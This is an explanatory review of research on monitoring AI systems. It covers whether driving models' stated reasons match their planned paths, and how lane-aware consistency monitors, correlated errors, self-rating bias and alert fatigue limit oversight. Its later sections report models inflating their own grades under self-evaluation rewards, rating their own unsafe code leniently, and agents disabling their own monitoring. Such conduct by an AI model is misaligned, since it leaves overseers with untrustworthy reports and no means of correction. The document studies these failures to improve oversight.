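The decoder that draws an Alpamayo model's path can respond to the camera images as well as to the reason. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA trained the language part to write a reason followed by a path spelled out in 128 tokens. Writing that many tokens takes too long on the road, so the car uses the decoder's path. NVIDIA trained the decoder to imitate paths from recorded drives, and this training did not reward agreement with the reason.

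NVIDIA then added reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. A program translates each path into simple actions, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and extracts the intended action from the model's stated reason. The output earns a point only if the two actions agree on both steering and speed. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning raised this consistency by 37%. But the model can earn the point by changing either the path or the reason to match the other. The point doesn't depend on whether the reason is true, although a second reward compares the reason with a reference answer.

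In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 171 papers on reasoning in driving models. They call after-the-fact rationalisation the core risk of reasons that describe the scene, because the text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner or decoder produced the action.

### Unreliable reasons

Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. They ran the model in AlpaSim, a simulator that uses scenes reconstructed from real drives, and chose the pairs to cover many kinds of scene and manoeuvre. Annotators judged each reason from the camera images and video, without using the path.

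They found 50 of the 150 reasons unreliable. Of these, 43 relied on something the images didn't support, seven proposed an unsafe manoeuvre, and six were incoherent (a few had two of these faults). One of the unsafe reasons proposed nudging left to overtake while a car was approaching in the opposite lane.

The reliability of the stated reasons depended heavily on the manoeuvre. Annotators accepted 61 of 75 reasons for keeping the lane and 40 of 52 for following another vehicle, but only 16 of 42 for changing lanes, 3 of 10 for speeding up to overtake and 3 of 8 for yielding. A monitor would therefore usually lack a sound reason when the car is about to change lanes, though it would usually have one on a routine stretch of road.

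One person labelled most of the pairs. A second labelled ten of them independently and agreed on the reliability of nine.

### The lane-aware monitor

For 26 of the 100 reliable reasons, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Detecting this automatically is hard because "nudge left" describes a movement within a lane, while the path is a list of positions measured from the car. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up well to the right of where it was pointing.

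Yu and colleagues' best monitor handles this with a map:

1. It takes one point from the path every 0.8 seconds and records the car's position, speed, sideways speed and acceleration there.
2. It finds the lanes near the car on a detailed road map and lists the routes the car could follow along them. It picks the route that fits the path best, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared sideways distances between the path and the centre of the lane.
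3. It measures the path against that route. For each point, it calculates how far the car has travelled along the lane and how far it is to the left or right of the centre.
4. It gives the reason and all these measurements to a judge, usually a language model, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

In one case, the model's stated plan was to nudge left because a trash bin stuck out into the lane. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading, so a judge given only the raw points raised an alarm. Relative to the lane, the car moved 1.5 metres left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, and the lane-aware monitor accepted the path.

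Yu and colleagues compare monitors by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of real mismatches that the monitor catches (1 minus the miss rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the lane-aware monitor raised 25 alarms, of which 21 were correct, a precision of 0.84. It caught 21 of the 26 mismatches, a recall of 0.81, which gives an F1 of 0.82. A simpler monitor that matched about 200 stock phrases to actions had an F1 of 0.38, slightly below the 0.41 that a monitor would score on these pairs by raising an alarm at every plan.

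| Judge | F1 with raw points | F1 with lane measurements | Mismatches caught with lane measurements (of 26) | False alarms with lane measurements (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 21 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 21 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 23 | 16 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 23 | 22 |

The lane measurements helped every judge, mainly by preventing false alarms on curves. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, did better with the measurements than Opus did without them. Jev 1.14 was the only judge timed at close to ten plans a second, and it had the lowest F1.

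Some of the remaining errors came from reading the reason too literally. When one plan was to stop, Qwen rejected it because the car was still creeping forward at a few centimetres per second. Other errors arose because the monitor gets no measurements of other vehicles. When the reason was to keep a distance from the car ahead, Qwen took mild acceleration as a sign that the gap was closing.

With a stricter threshold, where the monitor raises an alarm only at a score of 1, at least 77% of its alarms are right, but it catches no more than 42% of mismatches. That might suit a car that responds to an alarm with an emergency manoeuvre. Waiting for two alarms in a row has a similar effect. With Qwen as the judge, this raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 and cut recall from 0.88 to 0.60.

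### How many unsafe plans a mismatch reveals

A car may be safe even when its path doesn't match the model's stated reason, for example when the reason calls for a lane change but the path stays in the lane. Yu and colleagues therefore had annotators judge separately whether each path would create a hazard.

| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path doesn't match the reason | 7 | 19 | 26 |
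| Path matches the reason | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

A perfect mismatch detector would raise 26 alarms on these plans and catch 7 of the 9 unsafe ones. The other 19 alarms would be for safe plans, so its precision as a safety monitor would be only 27%. An alarm would still be evidence that a plan was unsafe, because fewer than 3% of the plans without a mismatch were unsafe.

The real monitor with Opus as its judge also caught 7 of the 9 unsafe plans, with 18 false alarms, so a better comparison of reason and path would barely have improved safety here. The method is limited because some dangerous plans match their stated reasons and most mismatched plans are harmless.

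Nine unsafe plans are too few for a precise estimate. By a standard calculation, 7 out of 9 is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 97%. Yu and colleagues also searched 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and found 15 more unsafe plans with reliable reasons. Ten of these plans didn't match their reasons. The lane-aware monitor flagged between 7 and 10 of the 15, depending on the judge, and had no clear advantage over the monitor with raw points.

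Two outside checks did worse on the original 100 plans. One raises an alarm when another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds. It caught 4 of the 9 unsafe plans, with 33 false alarms. The other looks for unusual camera images, and its better version caught 3, with 16 false alarms. Yu and colleagues call both checks simple reference points, partly because AlpaSim doesn't provide the traffic-light states and physical boundaries that stronger safety monitors need.

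#### Screening the reasons first

These figures exclude the 50 unreliable reasons, which a car would have to identify without human annotators. The full set of 150 contained 17 unsafe paths, 8 of which came with unreliable reasons. A perfect mismatch detector that worked only on reliable reasons would catch 7 of the 17.

If the car also had a perfect screen and treated every unreliable reason as an alarm, the two checks together would catch 15 of the 17 unsafe plans. But they would stop 76 of the 150 plans, 61 of them safe, and a car could not drive with that many stops. An unreliable reason might instead trigger a new plan or pass the decision to another check.

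It may be feasible to screen out incorrect reasons automatically. *When Reasoning Helps Action* describes a program called TRUST that reads the camera images and Alpamayo 1.5's reason as the model writes it. TRUST flagged 86.4% of incorrect reasons and 10.3% of correct ones. At those rates, it would flag about 43 of Yu and colleagues' 50 unreliable reasons and about 10 of their 100 reliable ones. However, the TRUST study relied on an AI judge to decide which reasons were correct. When a different AI judge checked 100 of the scenes, TRUST caught only 71.2% of the incorrect reasons.

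### Whether the reason causes the path

A consistency monitor, which checks whether a driving model's stated reason matches its planned path, can work even if the reason doesn't influence the path. But the reason must influence the path if an investigator is to use it to explain a crash, or if an engineer is to fix a bad path by correcting the reason.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested this by replacing a model's reason with different text and keeping everything else the same. They used CARLA, a driving simulator with computer-generated scenes. As a control, they took out each model's own reason and put it back, which changed nothing.

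When Alpamayo 1.5 was given a reason to brake for a nonexistent car on an empty road, its planned path became 0.39 metres shorter over the first two seconds. A reason to accelerate made the path 0.08 metres longer. These small changes add up when the model receives the same false reason at every step. With the reason to brake repeated this way, the car had travelled 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have.

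ORION, a driving VLA from another developer, responded very differently. A reason taken from a moment when it had braked shortened its path at 81.9% of planning steps, by 0.437 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had nearly the same effect, at 81.4% of steps and 0.429 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.846 metres. The text influenced the path, apparently through something other than its meaning.

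Yet ORION's paths agreed with its reasons more consistently than Alpamayo 1.5's did. ORION's paths matched the stated change in speed between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the situation. Alpamayo 1.5's matched only 13% of the time at medium distance from a stopped car, and 47% close to a crossing pedestrian. Many of these mismatches seem harmless, because the car slowed down early and the model kept writing that it should slow down after the car had almost stopped. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's reasons and paths agree because both respond to the same images. A buyer who compared the two models only on this agreement would choose ORION, even though its explanations affect its driving less.

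A model that acts on its stated reasons can also act on errors in them. Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle on the road and kept inserting into Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason the false claim that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false reason had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Without the false reason, the car stopped every time. A consistency monitor would not detect such an error, because the reason and the path would agree.

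#### The counterfactual study of October 2026

Alpamayo learned from real camera images, so CARLA's artificial scenes may have made it rely on text more than usual. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of their effects as an upper limit. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* tested Alpamayo on real recordings, along with ORION, the older Alpamayo-R1 and AutoVLA.

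The researchers edited each reason in several ways, for example by reversing its decision or by substituting one from another scene. Even a harmless rewording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect of an edit = path change after the edit − path change after a paraphrase

Blanking out the cameras moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 3.28 metres on average. Rewriting the decision to change its meaning moved the path 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing it did, or 19% of the camera effect. This was the largest effect of changed meaning among the four models.

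Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, so 19% may sound less important than it is. The same edit moved the car's position at the end of the path 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. Deleting the reason moved Alpamayo 1.5's path no more than a paraphrase did. The model therefore seems to plan much the same path without a reason, though a wrong reason can move the car away from that path.

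AutoVLA and ORION showed the opposite pattern, responding more when the text was removed or replaced with filler than to most changes in its meaning. Reversing the decision stated in ORION's text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. In both studies, then, the meaning of the reason affected Alpamayo 1.5's driving and had little or no effect on ORION's, though the studies suggest different sizes for the effect on Alpamayo.

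The October study probably understates how often Alpamayo 1.5's path matches its stated direction. When the model's reason called for a move left or right, the path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA. But the researchers measured the side from the car's original heading, not from the lane, so a bend in the road can affect the result. By that measure, the correct nudge around the trash bin would count as a contradiction. AutoVLA's leftward and rightward paths typically ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that its stated moves were mostly full turns, where a bend matters less.

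When the researchers erased objects from the images, none of the models' new reasons described those objects as still there, which is good evidence that the reasons depend on what the cameras show. The paths were less consistent. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, the model wrote that the car should nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

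### Whether better driving brings better explanations

Reinforcement learning could improve a model's driving without improving its explanations. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving but may not reflect how the model chose its action, from faithful reasoning, which does reflect it.

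On 200 driving samples, the researchers compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasons differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers also checked which version's path was closer to the recorded drive. The later version often had the better path even when its reason was no better or had become worse. But its steering improved most reliably when its reason had improved too, so the two weren't completely unrelated.

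Unchanged reasons are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they may seem. "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" can be the true reason for both a clumsy path and a smooth one, so the reason should stay the same if training only taught the model to follow the vehicle more smoothly.

Experiments that edit the reason suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens the reason's influence on the path. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in the released Alpamayo-R1, which lacks this training, than in Alpamayo 1.5. In the October study, substituting a reason from another scene moved Alpamayo-R1's path 0.07 metres more than a paraphrase did, compared with 0.48 metres more for Alpamayo 1.5. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language part and more training data, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. A path that follows its reason more closely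 is also an improvement only if the reason is sound.

Foutter and colleagues train a driving model using a second model that checks five links: between the images and the description of the scene, the description and the justification, the justification and the chosen manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the path, and the justification and the path. Rewarding these links raised their faithfulness score by 4% over training that rewarded agreement between justification and path, and by 18% over training that rewarded only accurate paths. They acknowledge that a model could pass all five checks and still have chosen its path by some process other than the one it stated.

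### Correcting a reason as the model writes it

If a reason influences the path, correcting it in time might prevent a bad manoeuvre. TRUST, the program that screens reasons, can also steer them. After each token, it estimates the chance that the finished reason will be correct. If the chance is too low, it takes the ten most likely next tokens and scores how promising the reason would be with each of them. It then changes their probabilities:

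new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × (score − average score))

A larger β makes the steering stronger. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote without steering that the car should nudge left around a stopped vehicle that didn't exist. With steering, it wrote that the car should stop for the stop sign ahead.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* reports that steering raised the share of correct reasons from 75.9% to 90.0%. It corrected 76.1% of the incorrect reasons and made 5.6% of the correct ones incorrect. In AlpaSim, the researchers focused on the 300 clips in which the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded drive. With steering, collisions in those clips fell from 46 (15.33%) to 32 (10.67%).

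The result for all 888 clips is much weaker. The collision rate fell from 16.22% (144 collisions) to 15.32% (136), which could easily be chance. These totals imply that collisions in the 588 easier clips rose from 98 to 104. Steering may help in hard scenes and have no effect, or do slight harm, elsewhere.

Some improvement was also likely on a second attempt because the clips were selected for the unsteered car's poor driving. That probably doesn't explain the whole reduction in collisions, because an alternative method, generating four reasons and keeping the best, left the rate in the hard clips unchanged at 15.33%. Steering more than doubled the number of times Alpamayo wrote that it should brake, from 2,701 to 6,066, so part of the benefit may come from generally more cautious driving. Steering also made each plan take about 81% longer to generate, which is a serious drawback in a car.

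The same method didn't improve the task performance of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. The share of correct statements about whether the arm was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the model's task success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The model succeeded in 86 of 100 tasks with its own reasons and in 90 when the researchers replaced them with gibberish. Correcting a reason can't improve the actions if they don't depend on its meaning, so a developer should run an editing experiment like Nguyen and colleagues' before adding such a system to a car.

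### Learning from a planner's own record

Another remedy is to improve the training examples. A driving VLA usually learns from reasons that people or other models wrote after watching a drive, so those reasons may not be the ones that determined the path. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the reasons from rule-based planners, which are programs that choose a path by applying explicit rules.

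1. A planner drives through a simulated scene. As it does, the researchers record which safety rules applied, which manoeuvres it considered, how it scored them and which one it chose.
2. A program turns this record into a short text with four parts: the scene, the constraint, the candidates and the decision.
3. The researchers train a language model to write this text from the camera images and then produce the planner's path.

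The researchers used three planners and chose the one that drove best in each type of scene. With three cameras, adding the detailed reasons to the training cut the average error over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26 metres. The share of paths with an error above a set limit fell from 8.30% to 6.40%. A shorter version of the reasons cut the average error almost as much, to 0.28 metres.

These are functional gains, in Foutter and colleagues' terms. Gao and colleagues argue that the reasons are tied to the paths by construction. This is true of the planner, but not necessarily of the model that imitates it, which could learn to write the planner's reasons without using them to draw its paths from the images. Testing this would require editing the trained model's reasons and checking whether its paths change accordingly.

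The error figures measure how closely the model copied the planner, not how safely it drove, because the car never followed the model's paths. The model also inherits the planners' weaknesses. When the researchers trained it only on a planner designed for following cars and changing lanes, its average error at three seconds was 3.60 metres.

### From the simulator to the road

Yu and colleagues ran their monitor on stored plans, so its alarms never changed how the car drove. Braking at a false alarm could itself cause a crash, and AlpaSim may not simulate such crashes accurately. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, other vehicles and pedestrians in the simulator repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. A following driver who would brake on a real road might hit the car in the simulator, and a pedestrian who would step back keeps walking. This limitation also applies to the collision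 rates for TRUST.

The lane-aware monitor also depends on an accurate map. If roadworks have moved the lanes, it could flag a car that correctly follows the temporary markings. The monitor is therefore likely to be wrong in some of the situations where a second check would be most useful.

The tests covered only a few models that anyone can download. NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super, the successor to Alpamayo 1.5, in August 2026, and its stated reasons may be more reliable or influence its paths differently. Driverless taxis may not produce written reasons. According to Gao and colleagues, the fleets already on the road use rule-based planners. If so, engineers can inspect the planner's record directly and don't need a language model's account.

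Even for Alpamayo 1.5, the published rates don't describe ordinary driving, because Yu and colleagues chose their 150 pairs for variety, so unusual scenes are overrepresented. Most driving is keeping a lane and following other cars, where the model's reasons were most reliable. Ordinary driving might therefore produce fewer mismatches than 26 in 100, but it would also produce far fewer unsafe plans than 9 in 100, so the share of alarms that point to real danger could be higher or lower than 27%.

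## How shared failures, false alarms and delay reduce the protection

Comparing a driving model's stated reason with its path can't reveal a danger when the two agree. More generally, no monitor can catch a mistake it shares with the model.

### Shared failures

Suppose 1% of a clinical assistant's outputs are harmful. If a monitor misses 20% of these, 0.2% of all outputs are harmful and unflagged. If it misses 60% because it shares the assistant's blind spots, 0.6% are. A hospital that measured the miss rate on another system's errors could expect 0.2% and get 0.6%.

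Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this overlap in a simple setting, where two models separately judge whether the same statements are true. The share of false statements that both accept depends on each model's error rate, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ:

share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

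Suppose one model accepts 5% of false statements and a second accepts 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both accept 0.5% of false statements. The average correlation between the answers of the 15 open models in the study was 0.25, and at that correlation both would accept about 2.1%. The second model would then miss 43% of the false statements the first one accepts, compared with 10% of false statements overall.

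Comparing two models' internal activity could expose shared errors if the models give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on that activity. The share of false statements that both models accepted was 13.3%, and the share that both classifiers accepted was 9.1%. The share fell because the classifiers were more accurate than the models' answers. The classifiers' errors were at least as correlated as the models' errors, and disagreement between two classifiers exposed only about 40% of the better one's mistakes.

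Pairing models from different families didn't help much either. With one type of classifier, it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose slightly.

Adding more models runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. A standard formula converts the average correlation between their errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

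effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. This is less of a concern for exam-style questions with a fixed answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although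 at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors. It also describes two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although nobody had publicly stated any link between them. A hospital that buys its assistant from one company and its monitor from another can't assume the two will fail independently.

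A consistency check can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check revealed between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset. In most of the remaining cases, at least one model had rejected the true statement and accepted the false one, which looks the same as a confident correct answer.

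### Models that judge their own work

A model that reviews its own output may lack the knowledge to spot errors, and may also rate its own work too favorably. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate computer code and varied where in the conversation the code appeared. When a user presented the code in a new conversation, the ratings separated working code from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated code it had written in its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one response.

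In one security test, a model was five times as likely to approve unsafe code when the conversation implied that the model had written it. Telling the model outright that it had written the code made little difference. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help.

A developer could easily miss this leniency. In the same coding test, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when the model rated another model's code, even when the conversation presented the code as the rater's own. A bank that tests a self-monitor on a ready-made set of bad decisions would therefore see a better result than it will get when the model judges decisions it has just made.

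Starting a new conversation for each check avoids most of the problem, but doesn't give the model new knowledge. In Jin and colleagues' tests on medical images, models still accepted most wrong answers in a new conversation.

Some apparent leniency may be inability, since a model that can't answer a question often can't mark it either. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier studies in which models seemed to favour their own answers. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured whether the judge was just as likely to prefer it. Only about half of the earlier results stayed statistically significant.

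This doesn't explain the coding result, because Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same code. A hospital can reduce favouritism by hiding who wrote a diagnosis, but a model that lacks the relevant knowledge needs new information, such as a test result or a second reader who knows more.

### Training pressure on reports

Suppose a lender trains its model with a penalty for every decision the model reports as doubtful. The model can reduce the penalty by making fewer doubtful decisions or by reporting fewer of them, and reporting fewer is usually much easier to learn.

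*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested an extreme version of this with two small models. In each of 500 rounds, a model did a task, such as summarising a news article in one sentence, and then graded its own work between 0 and 1. In one setup, this grade was the model's reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward depended only on an outside measure of the work.

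When Llama-3.1-8B was rewarded according to its own grades for its summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95, but the summaries' accuracy on an outside measure stayed near 0.05. A model trained only on that outside measure reached about 0.20. Training had taught the self-grading model to give high grades rather than write good summaries.

Separating the grade from the reward reduced grade inflation but did not eliminate it. On summaries, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Inflation was much smaller when the task was to decide whether a film review was positive, at about 0.20 even when grades set the reward. Africa and Ting suspect that vague tasks make inflation more attractive. If they are right, inflation is likely to be a bigger problem for discharge summaries than for yes-or-no decisions.

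No sensible lender would reward a model solely on the grade it gives itself, and a larger model might behave differently. But a weaker form of the same pressure can arise without training. If a bank tries five versions of a model and keeps the one that reports the fewest problems, it may have picked the version that leaves out the most problems instead of the best one.

The natural remedy is to reward accurate reports, as OpenAI tried to do with its confession training. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes another attempt, in which an AI agent received a reward when its self-evaluations matched its real success rate. Without this reward, the agent completed fewer tasks but rated itself more highly.

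Checking a model's reports about itself requires knowing the real outcomes. A hospital often learns later whether a diagnosis was right, but a lender almost never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. The lender therefore has little to compare the model's reports with in exactly the cases where bias does harm.

Developers also need to prevent the model from tampering with its monitor. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened their own monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

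### False alarms

Even a monitor that doesn't share the model's blind spots can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, a monitor that catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise 80 real alarms and 495 false ones.

precision = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

Here r is the share of outputs that are harmful, c is the share of harmful outputs that the monitor catches, and f is its false alarm rate. The table shows the same monitor applied to a worse model and a better one.

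| Harmful outputs in 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

As the model improves, each alarm is less likely to be correct, even if the monitor stays the same. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking all 575 takes 48 hours, or 36 minutes for each harmful output found. A 5% false alarm rate is also optimistic compared with the monitors tested so far in medicine and driving.

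#### What clinicians do with alerts

The software that clinicians use to order drugs in hospitals warns them about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, but they can override the warnings. In the 23 studies covered by *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. At UZ Leuven, a Belgian hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions over two years, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

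Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that the alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may have a good reason for the order. The review of 23 studies found that between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate, so a high override rate can mean that clinicians are correctly ignoring a bad system.

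*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alarms can turn overriding into a habit, so clinicians overlook the true ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on nurses' self-reports and measured everything at one time, so it can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

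These were mostly warnings about drugs, not reports from a language model about its own errors. Doctors might pay more attention to a model that explains why its answer may be wrong, but its warnings would have to compete with all the alerts they already receive.

#### What clinicians do when the machine seems sure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

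When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions and included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, so the exact figures don't carry over to real clinics. But the fall was large even among very experienced radiologists.

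*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the reasons for a recommendation doesn't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. This is a problem for self-monitoring, which often relies on a person to spot errors by reading the model's explanation.

Together, alert fatigue and automation bias could make a decent monitor worse than none. Suppose doctors working without a monitor would notice 50 of the 100 harmful outputs, and a monitor flags 80 of them. If the doctors are so tired of false alarms that they dismiss half of the real ones, and they no longer look closely at anything unflagged, they stop only 40. With the same monitor, they would stop 82 if they acted on 90% of the real alarms and still noticed half of the 20 harmful outputs it missed.

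### Delay and fallback

A moving car can't wait while somebody checks an alarm, as a loan or a diagnosis often can. A monitor that checks ten plans a second checks 36,000 an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 36 false alarms an hour. Yu and colleagues' best monitor raised false alarms on 4 of 74 plans, or more than 5%, which would mean over 1,900 an hour if ordinary driving produced the same rate.

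Waiting for two alarms in a row probably prevents fewer false alarms than simple arithmetic suggests. If false alarms affected 0.1% of plans at random, two in a row would occur about once every 28 hours. But consecutive plans tend to share failures because they come from nearly identical images. Whatever confused the monitor once will probably confuse it again a tenth of a second later. Waiting also delays the response to a real danger.

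A car therefore needs responses that match how serious and how certain the alarm is. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, propose several for a car that runs more than one AI perception model:

- If one perception model disagrees with the others about an object near the car, the car stops using that model's output.
- If the scene contains something unlike the training data, the car switches to a simpler program without AI. This program groups laser measurements into objects and classifies them by size and shape. The car can then continue under restrictions, such as a lower top speed.
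- If it can't continue safely, it makes a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.
- If the danger is immediate, it makes an emergency stop.

A remote operator can step in when the car can't resolve the problem itself.

The simpler program is useful because it works differently from the AI models. It wasn't trained on images, so it can't have learned the same wrong association from them. Both may still fail at once for other reasons, such as thick fog.

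Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors on a Volkswagen in a car park. In one test, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the laser-based model did not recognise a vehicle. The car made an emergency stop, which was reasonable whichever model was right, because the box was in the way. A good fallback doesn't require the car to work out which component is wrong before it acts.

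In the other test, the car also stopped when a person lay in the road, a situation the camera model had not seen in training. These demonstrations did not measure how often the monitors fail. Aslam and colleagues had not yet tested the switch to the simpler program, which is probably the hardest part. Stopping is also much safer in a car park than in the fast lane of a motorway.

Handing control to a human driver is a poor response to a single bad plan. Suppose the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 69 metres in that time and completes most of the 6.4-second path that Alpamayo 1.5 planned. A handover makes more sense for a problem that develops slowly, such as a sensor getting dirty, but the car still has to drive safely until the driver is ready.

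### When a weak monitor is worth having

An imperfect monitor can still be useful. At a precision of 14%, people check about seven alarms for every harmful output they find. Seven checks are worth doing to find a missed heart attack if each means looking again at a heart tracing, but they may not be if each means an unnecessary scan. In a car, a false alarm does far less harm if the response is to ease off the accelerator than if it is to brake hard, so a monitor that is too unreliable to trigger an emergency stop might still be good enough to slow the car down.

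A lender can check alarms even more easily, because a program can rerun each flagged application with a different neighbourhood before anyone looks at it. Suppose the rerun confirms 72 of the 80 real alarms and wrongly confirms 25 of the 495 false ones. A loan officer then has 97 alarms to review instead of 575, and about three-quarters of them are real. The rerun wrongly dismisses the other 8 real alarms, so the lender should keep a record of them.

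A weak signal can also help people decide what to check when there is no alarm. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank statements that both classifiers had accepted by how likely they were to be false. Of the 10% ranked most likely to be false, between 31% and 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. The detector did much worse on types of statement it hadn't trained on, with an AUROC of about 0.65. A hospital that can recheck only a tenth of its unflagged summaries could find more errors with such a ranking than by picking summaries at random, provided it had trained the detector on similar cases.

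The harder condition is that nobody should assume an output is safe because the monitor didn't flag it. In the example with 10,000 outputs, 1% of all outputs are harmful, compared with 0.2% of unflagged ones. If the monitor shares the model's blind spots and misses 60% of harmful outputs, the figure for unflagged outputs rises to 0.6%. A doctor who then reviews those outputs less carefully gives up a real check in return for little protection. The doctor can't tell from the lack of alarms which kind of monitor is in use, so the hospital has to keep checking some of the unflagged outputs.

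## What evidence would justify relying on self-monitoring

A hospital starts to rely on a self-monitor when it lets the lack of an alarm replace another check, for example by allowing doctors to skim summaries the monitor hasn't flagged. Justifying this requires evidence that the monitor misses very few errors.

### What regulators and standards ask for

#### Banking

In April 2026, the three US federal banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, SR 26-2, 2026). The new guidance describes validation as examining a model's design, comparing its outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it in use. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts with enough independence and influence to get a model changed. A model that answers questions about its own decisions lacks that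 independence.

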